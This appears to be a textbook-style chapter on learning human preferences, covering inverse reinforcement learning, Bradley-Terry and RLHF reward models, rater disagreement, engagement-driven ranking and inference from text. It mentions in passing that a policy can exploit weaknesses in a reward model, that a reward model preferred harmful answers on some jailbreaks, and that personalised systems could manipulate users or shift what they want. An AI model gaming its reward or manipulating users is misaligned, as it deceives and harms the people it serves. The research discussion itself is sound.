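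In both models a hill is as bad as 15 extra minutes, but the strength of the preference differs. If one cyclist takes the flat route 73% of the time and another takes it 95% of the time, the second may dislike the hill more, or she may have the same tastes and make fewer mistakes. A city that used the inferred weights to decide which cyclist would gain more from a tunnel would be relying on a guess about how consistently each one chooses.

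### Assumptions that restore a single answer

The usual remedy is to fix the reward of one action in every state, such as zero for doing nothing, which supplies the missing 100 numbers. If the modeller knows that the ride from the market to work is worth −2, reward B is impossible. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong fixed value still fits the data perfectly but may make wrong forecasts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows the modeller to fix the average reward over several actions instead, and this average can sometimes come from data. For example, records of how past patients fared could fix the average reward of standard care.

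Observing behaviour in a second environment can replace some of these assumptions. Observing the cyclist during the roadworks would distinguish reward A from reward B, since one predicts 73% left turns and the other almost none. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. They also cite Yao and colleagues (2024), who showed that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the reward and the discount factors.

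The modeller can also restrict the form of the reward, for example by making it depend only on minutes and hills. This is convenient, but such a reward can't represent a dread of the market. If the cyclist does dread the market, the model will wrongly attribute the effect of that dread to the minutes or the hills.

All these remedies assume that the modeller knows what people believe about the effects of their actions. If the modeller instead knows what people want, their behaviour can sometimes reveal what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. Given that goal, the direction of each serve revealed what the player believed about the chances of winning from it.

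Knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict its behaviour in new situations if its beliefs are hidden. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for AI agents. In one example, a medical system has correctly learned the effects of two treatments on its usual patients. It must then treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit all the records but imply that different treatments are better for these patients. Without any data, the difference in expected utility between the treatments could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The records narrow the range to between −0.4 and 0.8, so an observer still can't tell which treatment the system will choose. The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally on its beliefs, and people are unlikely to be easier to predict.

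### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a way of planning

So far the observer has known how people turn rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner, and it includes all of a person's skill and all of their biases. The observer sees only the policy. If a cyclist always takes the flat route, all of these pairs explain it:

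| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best option | Hills are bad |
| Chooses the worst option | Hills are good |
| Takes the flat route whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Chooses the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |

A perfect maximiser of *R* and a perfect minimiser of −*R* always act alike. In symbols, if −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

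$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. A second environment settled the question about the market, but it doesn't help here, because the minimiser of −*R* behaves like the maximiser of *R* in every environment. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that data can't change the relative probability of two theories that make the same predictions.

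This ambiguity matters when a machine acts on the inferred reward, because it would look for flat routes under one explanation of the cyclist's behaviour and hills under another. A grocer who only wants to forecast sales can ignore it. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to measure how badly the machine could do. Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves and the best that any policy could achieve. If any reward might be the true one, then for every policy the machine could follow, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

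### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Turning a maximiser of *R* into a minimiser of −*R* takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long.

The strangest explanations of a person's behaviour are among the shortest. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. An explanation in which the person has no preferences and simply acts as she does needs only that program and a line or two more. A sensible explanation must also specify where the person goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last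 digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to include the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are short, and that *R* and −*R* are about equally simple, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, but choosing that language would require already knowing the correct explanation. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation must be longer. The result about *R* and −*R* doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

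### Replies

People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what sensible behaviour looks like. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. Even the weak assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones rules out the possibility that someone is perfectly minimising their reward. Softmax choice is a stronger assumption that specifies exactly how often people err. It is hard to find assumptions that allow for systematic mistakes without making every reward fit the behaviour again. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one promising approach, a program that starts by assuming softmax choice and then adjusts its planner to the behaviour of someone who makes systematic errors.

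Another reply is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing with great confidence. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. We could tell these explanations apart if we could see whether she was thinking about the cards or Bob's behaviour. But we would first have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards, and that takes further assumptions. It would be easier to watch what Alice does when she already knows Bob's hand, though we would still be assuming that she acts to get what she wants.

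Asking a person what she wants doesn't fully solve the problem, because her answer is also an action. Someone who always acted to frustrate her own wishes would describe them wrongly. Nobody believes that people are like this, but ordinary answers have problems too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say about their values. They also cite Slovic and Tversky (1974), who asked people which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. The participants disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Asking people is still very useful if we assume that they mostly try to tell the truth, but somebody has to decide which of their answers to count.

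### Which errors a model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate studied what happens when an algorithm has unlimited data but assumes the wrong model of how a person chooses. To pass the looser of their two tests, the inferred reward must have the same best policies as the true reward. To pass the stricter one, it must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

| Model the algorithm assumes | Errors that pass the looser test | Errors that pass the stricter test |
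|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | None; it can fail even without an error |
| Softmax choice | Any, if the best action in each state is still the most frequent | Only a wrong sensitivity |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The softmax model here values each action by the best behaviour that could follow it, as in Bayesian IRL. Its result under the looser test is reassuring. If cyclists at Mill Street took the flat route 60% of the time instead of the 73% the formula implies, the algorithm would put the hill at about 12 minutes instead of 15, but would still rank the flat route higher.

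None of the three models is guaranteed to pass either test if the discount factor is wrong, or if the algorithm is wrong about where actions lead. In the market example, rewards A and B produce identical behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.5, the market route is worth −3 under reward A and −7 under reward B, while the canal is worth −4 under both, so the market is better under reward A and the canal is better under reward B. Skalse and Abate found this result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

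These tests are pass or fail, so the 2022 paper leaves open whether a slightly wrong discount factor would give only a slightly wrong reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a set limit. They concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

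Rare actions are one example of how nearly the same behaviour could fit different preferences. If one cyclist in 1,000 takes the main road instead of a quiet street, a softmax choice model implies a utility gap of 6.9. If one in 10,000 does, the gap is 9.2. If each minute of riding counts for 0.2, the difference between those gaps equals more than 11 minutes of riding, yet it depends on the behaviour of fewer than one cyclist in 1,000, and a few people taking a wrong turn could account for it.

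Errors about which options people had can also be catastrophic in some cases, according to work by Freedman and colleagues cited in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An everyday example is the cyclist who does not know about the tunnel.

The theorems show what can go wrong, but not how wrong a typical estimate is. Google's route model surely misdescribes how travellers choose, yet it still improved the suggested routes. However, Google tested the model by checking whether it matched people's trips, and a model with the wrong reward can pass that test.

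### People who are still learning

Most IRL algorithms assume that a person chooses in the same way throughout the record. But a new subscriber to a film service may try every genre before discovering that she likes thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about such a person from seeing her choices but not how much she enjoyed them. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

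The first assumption is only that a film viewer's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero over time. An observer who always guesses that her latest choice is her favourite then does almost as well as she does. If each film is worth between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds hers by at most 1. But the observer can't recover the rest of her preferences. A viewer who watches only thrillers may detest comedies or like them just as much as thrillers, and her choices are perfect either way. The observer's total error in estimating her preferences can therefore keep growing in proportion to the number of choices, whatever method the observer uses.

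The observer can learn more about her preferences if her mistakes are informative. Suppose she follows softmax choice based on her current estimates of how much she likes each genre, and these estimates approach the truth. The observer can then infer her preferences from the logarithm of how often she has chosen each genre so far. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if her own total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the observer's grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. Her early exploratory choices do no lasting harm because later choices eventually outnumber them. However, the observer has to know how sensitive her choices are to her estimates, and the guarantee is weak for genres she rarely chooses.

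### How far ahead people look

Standard IRL also assumes that people consider all future consequences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the planning depth vary with the situation. The method trains several planners that share one reward. Each planner adds up the reward over a different number of steps and estimates the value of everything beyond that. A separate network sets each planner's weight in each state. The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. The table gives the share of actions predicted correctly on held-out data.

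| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth for everyone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the depth change within an episode, rather than holding it fixed, added 3 percentage points for pedestrians and 4 for drivers. For pedestrians, a single limited depth already gave most of the gain over the standard method. Behavioural cloning still predicted best, as expected of a method trained directly on people's actions.

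Nobody knows the true reward in these tasks, so we cannot tell from better predictions whether the inferred reward is closer to what people want. The new rewards were fairly similar to those from the standard method, with average correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers.

Kim and colleagues also looked for links with personality. Pedestrians whose inferred depth varied less reported more anxiety, but the link was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for task performance. Among drivers, a larger increase in depth near another car was associated with more impulsive behaviour in daily life, and this link was clearer after the same adjustment. However, the increase was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model, so it is not yet a dependable measure of an individual.

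### Impatience that depends on the date

The task that Beshears and colleagues describe has a cost of 4 and a later benefit of 6. It was worth 1 in advance but −1 on the day. With a sensitivity of 1, 73% of such people would commit to it the day before, but only 27% would choose to do it on the day. An analyst who knows the cost and assumes a constant discount factor of 0.9 will infer a benefit of about 5.7 from the commitments and 3.3 from the decisions on the day. No constant factor can reconcile these two estimates, because a constant factor makes the task's value smaller in advance but can't change it from negative to positive.

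This error also falls outside what the softmax model can tolerate. With a benefit of 6 and a constant factor of 0.9, doing the task is the better choice, but most people don't do it on the day. This violates the condition for passing even Skalse and Abate's looser test, that the best action is also the most frequent.

One solution is to build the bias into the model. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2015 work by Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which the first stretch of waiting reduces a reward's value the most. Evans and colleagues also showed that treating such biases as random noise can fail, because someone who keeps making the same mistake then appears to want the result. Their approach works only for biases the modeller has thought to include. The modeller must also decide whether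 a person's plan or their delay in carrying it out shows what they want.

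## Learning from comparisons, ratings and clicks

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can demonstrate the task, and often nobody can. A cyclist who can show a city which route she likes can't show a simulated robot how to do a backflip, but she can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Preference modelling infers a reward function from judgements like this. Online services also learn from clicks and viewing time, which are easy to collect in huge amounts but harder to interpret.

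### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose a person compares two chatbot answers, A and B, and *r* is the score that a model gives each answer. Softmax choice with a sensitivity of 1, applied to two options, depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The logistic function σ turns any gap into a probability. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

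Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable, or equivalently minimising the loss

$$L = -\sum \ln \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If A scores 1 more than B, the model expects people to prefer A 73% of the time. A judgement for A then adds 0.31 to the loss, and a judgement for B adds 1.31. Surprising judgements also move the scores more. Each judgement for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and each judgement for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73, so the changes cancel out when 73% of judgements favour A. As with the cyclists' routes, the fitted gap is the logarithm of the odds.

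The scores also predict comparisons that nobody has made. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the score gap between A and C is 2, which predicts that they'll prefer A to C 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent a group that mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Because only the gaps count, a high score doesn't mean an answer is good. For this reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing such a model on held-out comparisons instead of treating its scores as absolute utilities.

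### Training on the learned scores

A reward model is usually a neural network that calculates a score from the content of an answer, so it can score answers that nobody has judged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work for complex tasks. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without giving them a reward function. Contractors watched pairs of clips of their behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. The researchers kept refitting the reward model to the latest judgements while the robots and programs practised to increase their predicted reward. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about an hour of human feedback.

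Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new judgements during training kept the program from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, the formula assigns almost no probability to someone mistakenly choosing a very bad clip over a very good one, so a single such mistake can distort the scores.

The same approach became the standard way to train chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the usual steps. A developer starts with a language model that has learned from large amounts of text, collects comparisons of its answers from many people, and fits one reward model to all of them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty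 for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is useful because the reward model may be wrong about answers unlike those people judged. If π₀ is the original model and λ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the original model produces A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A, so the fitted gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The trained model then produces A 60% of the time if λ is 1, and 98% of the time if λ is 0.1. A weak penalty can therefore make the chatbot almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer.

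Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative from 2023, skips the separate reward model. It uses the formula above to write the gap in scores in terms of the language model's own probabilities, then trains the language model on the Bradley-Terry loss. Pairwise comparisons remain the standard input for both methods, according to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026). The judge can also be a model. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a model that processes images and text judges a simulated robot arm's attempts, in pairs or as ranked lists. A ranked list counts as a series of softmax choices, first the best attempt, then the best of the rest, and so on. Using a model as the judge saves human time, but the reward model then learns the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

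### When raters disagree

Pooling the judgements hides how much each person cares. Suppose two groups value answers A and B on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Strongly prefers B | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.36 | 0.70 |

If everyone always picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the pooled model gives it a lead of 0.41, even though B is worth almost twice as much on average. A's lead would be the same if the minority who prefer B hardly cared which answer they got.

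In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer American students pay for university. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when each person's choices are consistent, no algorithm can always rank answers by their average value from comparisons alone, however many it has. But if people differ only by random noise that affects every answer in the same way, the pooled scores rank the answers correctly.

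Numerical ratings could solve the problem in the table, because averaging them would put B ahead. But averaging assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Christiano and colleagues also found that people in some tasks gave comparisons more easily than scores.

The result also depends on which answers people compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters compare every pair equally often, the pooled model ranks answers by their average share of wins, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose the developer adds an answer C, which the majority ranks last and the minority ranks between B and A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B ranks first. This gives raters a reason to lie, because the majority could return A to first place by pretending to prefer C to B.

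When people choose inconsistently, their choices reveal some of the missing information about how strong their preferences are. If everyone in the table follows softmax choice with a sensitivity of 1, the majority picks A only 52% of the time, because its preference is weak, and the minority picks A 27% of the time. A then wins 42% of all comparisons, so the pooled model ranks B higher. A ranks higher only if the sensitivity is above about 16.

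Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average value a method can lose in the worst case. With a sensitivity of 5 and one comparison per person, any method can end up with only about 40% of the best achievable average. The worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad when people's choices are fairly consistent, and it can be far worse when the trained model must stay close to the original. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback comes close to the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority of comparisons. But with only A and B to choose from, it still picks A whenever A wins most comparisons, so it can't always protect a minority with strong preferences.

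Disagreement can also come from the instructions raters are given. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues took a reward model trained on both kinds of judgement and tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the jailbreaks. They then trained a model that gives each answer a range of scores, which is wide where judgements conflict. Ranking answers by the low end of the range reduced the figure to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

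### Pooled or individual preferences

A chatbot can answer each user differently, whereas a vote must produce one result for everyone. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should use this flexibility. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like caveats, pooled training favours directness for everybody, even though the chatbot could give each group the style it prefers. A developer could add a personal component to a shared reward model, train a small set of extra weights for each user, or put notes about the user in the prompt. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over unpersonalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. Those scores don't directly measure whether users are better off.

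Cost is probably the easiest objection to answer, since existing software can run thousands of these small sets of weights on a single graphics processor, and some methods need only a few examples from each user. Another objection is that hundreds of millions of people already find chatbots useful. Gârbacea replies that they have never had a personalised version to compare, which is a fair point but doesn't show that they would prefer one. Others object that preferences are too unstable to learn, or that developers should improve general capabilities first. Gârbacea answers that tastes in style are fairly stable even if urgency varies, and that an answer pitched at the wrong level is also a failure of performance.

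Critics also worry that nobody could audit or regulate billions of models that all behave differently. Gârbacea proposes letting tone, length and technical level vary while holding factual accuracy and safety fixed, with extra safeguards for value-laden topics. The boundary may be hard to draw in practice. A user's dislike of caveats is a preference about style, but following it by removing a warning about a drug's side effects would change the information they get.

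The most serious objection to personalisation is that a detailed profile of someone's values and weaknesses could help a system manipulate them. Gârbacea responds that forcing the majority's preferences on everyone is also manipulation. This is unconvincing, because a uniform style need not deceive anyone or exploit a weakness. The proposal to let users inspect, correct and delete their profiles is a better answer. Personalisation also leaves the risk that a system will learn to change what its users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this risk.

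### When more engagement means less welfare

Most online services have few explicit judgements to learn from, so they rank content by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Ranking this way assumes that people watch what they want to watch. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how this assumption can mislead even a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness.

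In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self wants another one, in which case the user keeps watching without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It stays interested after each video with probability *q*. While it is interested, each video is worth *v* on average, and each also uses up time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. The expected number of videos *T* and the expected welfare *S*, by the reflective self's standards, are

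$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first part covers the videos she wants to watch, and the second covers those she watches because she can't stop. The reflective self anticipates this and avoids the platform if *S* would be negative. The table shows the results when *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8.

| Pull on the impulsive self (*p*) | Videos per session | Welfare |
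|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

If a platform measured only the number of videos watched, it would seem to be improving until the user suddenly left. That number also doesn't distinguish harmful growth from useful growth. Sessions would also average nine videos if *p* were zero and the reflective self stayed interested for longer, but welfare would then be 18 instead of 6.

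A stronger pull isn't always bad, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Engagement can also mislead because a series of long tutorials may hold a user's attention when one short video would have served her better. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal if no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable. They suggest checking these conditions with small surveys, for example by asking people how long they had meant to stay. In the third row of the table, the answer would be five videos instead of nine.

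The model is theoretical, and it assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the person's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann say that behaviour alone can't justify this kind of normative assumption.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

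The table shows how tweets chosen by the engagement ranking differed from the newest tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much tweets in the newest-first feed varied.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
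| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Participants in the audit liked the ranking's choices only slightly more overall, and liked its political choices less. This fits the idea that what people engage with can differ from what they want on reflection, but mainly for politics, and the difference there was small. The audit also can't show that impulsive clicking caused the difference, and participants may have given the answers they thought they should.

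The researchers then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by their stated wishes. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. In the Facebook audit, by contrast, engagement ranking favoured the user's own group, defined there by race. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. A larger pool of tweets might have included more civil posts from opponents. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

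### Treating all feedback as a choice

Comparisons, demonstrations and clicks seem to need separate theories, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single one. They treat every piece of feedback as a softmax choice. The designer specifies which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option stands for, which they call its grounding. The probability that the person picks option *c* from the set *C* is then

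$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

where ψ(*c*) is the behaviour that *c* stands for and β is the sensitivity.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours shown | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have demonstrated | The behaviour itself |
| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Stopping now, or carrying on |
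| Instruction | Everything the person could have asked for | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected |

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and its owner switches it off. If she cares about the rug, stopping is worth 2 more to her than carrying on, so with a sensitivity of 1 she would switch the robot off 88% of the time. If she doesn't care, carrying on is worth 1 more, and she would do so 27% of the time. If the robot initially assigned equal probability to both cases, it should now assign a 77% probability to her caring about the rug.

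Because the same formula describes every kind of feedback, a robot can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities. It can also work out which kind to request next. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons were better for later refinements. Researchers still use the framework, for example in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026). *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends it to ratings, and *MAVRL* (2026) learns from comparisons, demonstrations and stops, each with its own model of error. However, *MAVRL* uses feedback simulated with formulas that the researchers chose, so its results can't show whether real people follow those formulas.

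The method can fail badly if the designer is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. In the paper's simulations, a robot learned how much a person wanted to avoid lava. The typical error did no harm, but the average loss was high when the robot's list included a better option that the person lacked and omitted some that she had. Her choice could then be the worst on the robot's list, which led the robot to infer the opposite of what she wanted. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a longer list of options may be safer. Inferring preferences from clicks risks the same mistake, since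 a user who opens the first post may never have seen the tenth.

Wrong assumptions about how people choose also matter. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming softmax choice harmed learning far more than the irrational behaviour itself did, and some biases helped when the robot knew about them. Softmax choice is also a poor model of limited reasoning because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, a person would have to know the exact value of every option to follow the formula perfectly.

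*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering the sensitivity for judgements where bias is likely, so that they count for less. Doing the same for impulsive clicks would limit the damage, but even with a sensitivity of zero, the system would only ignore a click and still couldn't learn that the user wished she had stopped.

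## Inferring what people want from what they write

People often write things in reviews, emails and conversations with chatbots that their clicks can't show, such as that they wish they had stopped watching something. Researchers first used text as evidence of what people want by counting words, and later by training classifiers on posts and likes. Language models can now read a person's history and describe what that person seems to want.

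### What a sentence adds to a choice

Suppose a cyclist who takes the flat route at Mill Street writes, "My knee is bad, so I'm avoiding the hill until spring, unless I'm late." Her rides alone would suggest a fixed dislike of hills. Her message explains why she is avoiding the hill, when she makes an exception, and when she expects to ride it again. We can therefore learn something from it about her spring rides that we couldn't learn from a record of her winter rides.

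Words can also separate preferences that lead to the same choice. Suppose a grocer's cheapest coffee is also its only organic one. Customers who care about organic farming and customers who care about price are equally likely to click on it. But one customer types "the organic one, please" to the grocer's chatbot. If 90% of the first group would phrase the request that way and 20% of the second group would, the probability that she cares about organic farming rises from 50% to

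$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 82\%$$

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to requests for flights. Its model treats an instruction as both a command and evidence of what the speaker values in general. The inference depends on the setting. If the shop labels the coffee "organic" in large letters, perhaps 80% of the bargain hunters would use the word too, and the probability that a shopper who uses it cares about organic coffee would be only 53%.

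Text can mislead because people write for a reader. "No rush" may be politeness, and a job applicant who writes that she loves a challenge may be saying what the employer wants to hear. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Telling more than we can know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right most often, but nobody gave its position as a reason. A model that relied on their explanations would infer preferences that had nothing to do with the choice.

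### Traits from words and likes

Much of the early work predicted personality rather than specific wants. Psychologists often describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A trait is only indirect evidence of a want. An extravert probably enjoys parties more than most people, but may still want to stay home tonight.

The psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues developed Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and emotional language. Researchers compare these counts with people's questionnaire scores. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people, in which the word categories explained about 5% of the variation in Big Five personality traits on average. That corresponds to a correlation of about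 0.22. If the scores follow bell curves, someone whose words suggest above-average extraversion is above average about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Facebook likes predicted personality somewhat better. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) condensed the likes of each of more than 58,000 volunteers into 100 numbers, then used regression to predict personality questionnaire scores from those numbers. The correlations ranged from 0.29 for conscientiousness to 0.43 for openness, so the likes explained between 8% and 18% of the variation. Likes predicted group membership much better. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time.

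Language models don't automatically improve on this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire from text they had written. The predictions often stayed close to the population average or to what the model would have guessed without the text. Such predictions can have a low average error because most people are fairly close to average, but they fail for unusual people, for whom a personal prediction would be most informative. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

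### Questions and edits

If a chatbot can't tell whether a customer wants organic coffee or cheap coffee, it can ask whether she would pay €1 more for organic. A question is useful if people with different preferences would answer it differently. In the best case, each yes-or-no answer halves the number of possibilities, so 20 answers can single out one from about a million.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) uses the game Twenty Questions to test how well models infer what a user wants. One model plays a user with a hidden object, such as an animal or a landmark. Another asks questions and must state its best guess after every turn, and a third checks the guess. The object is fixed from the start, whereas a real customer may not decide what she wants until a chatbot asks, and the wording of the question may influence her answer.

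Questions also take up people's time, so a system may ask only when it is unsure. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a language model predicted how individual crowd workers would answer survey questions on a seven-point scale. If the model gave its answer a probability above 75%, the system used that answer, and otherwise it asked the worker. The system answered 51% of the questions without asking the worker. This saves effort, but nobody corrects the model when it is confident and wrong.

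Edits give a chatbot evidence of what a user wants without its having to ask. If it drafts an email and the user deletes the apology, she has in effect chosen the version without the apology over the version with it. In the framework of Jeon, Milli and Dragan, the edit is a choice between keeping the draft and changing it, so it also shows that the improvement was worth the effort. An unedited draft is harder to interpret, because she may have liked it or been in a hurry.

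### Information people try to hide

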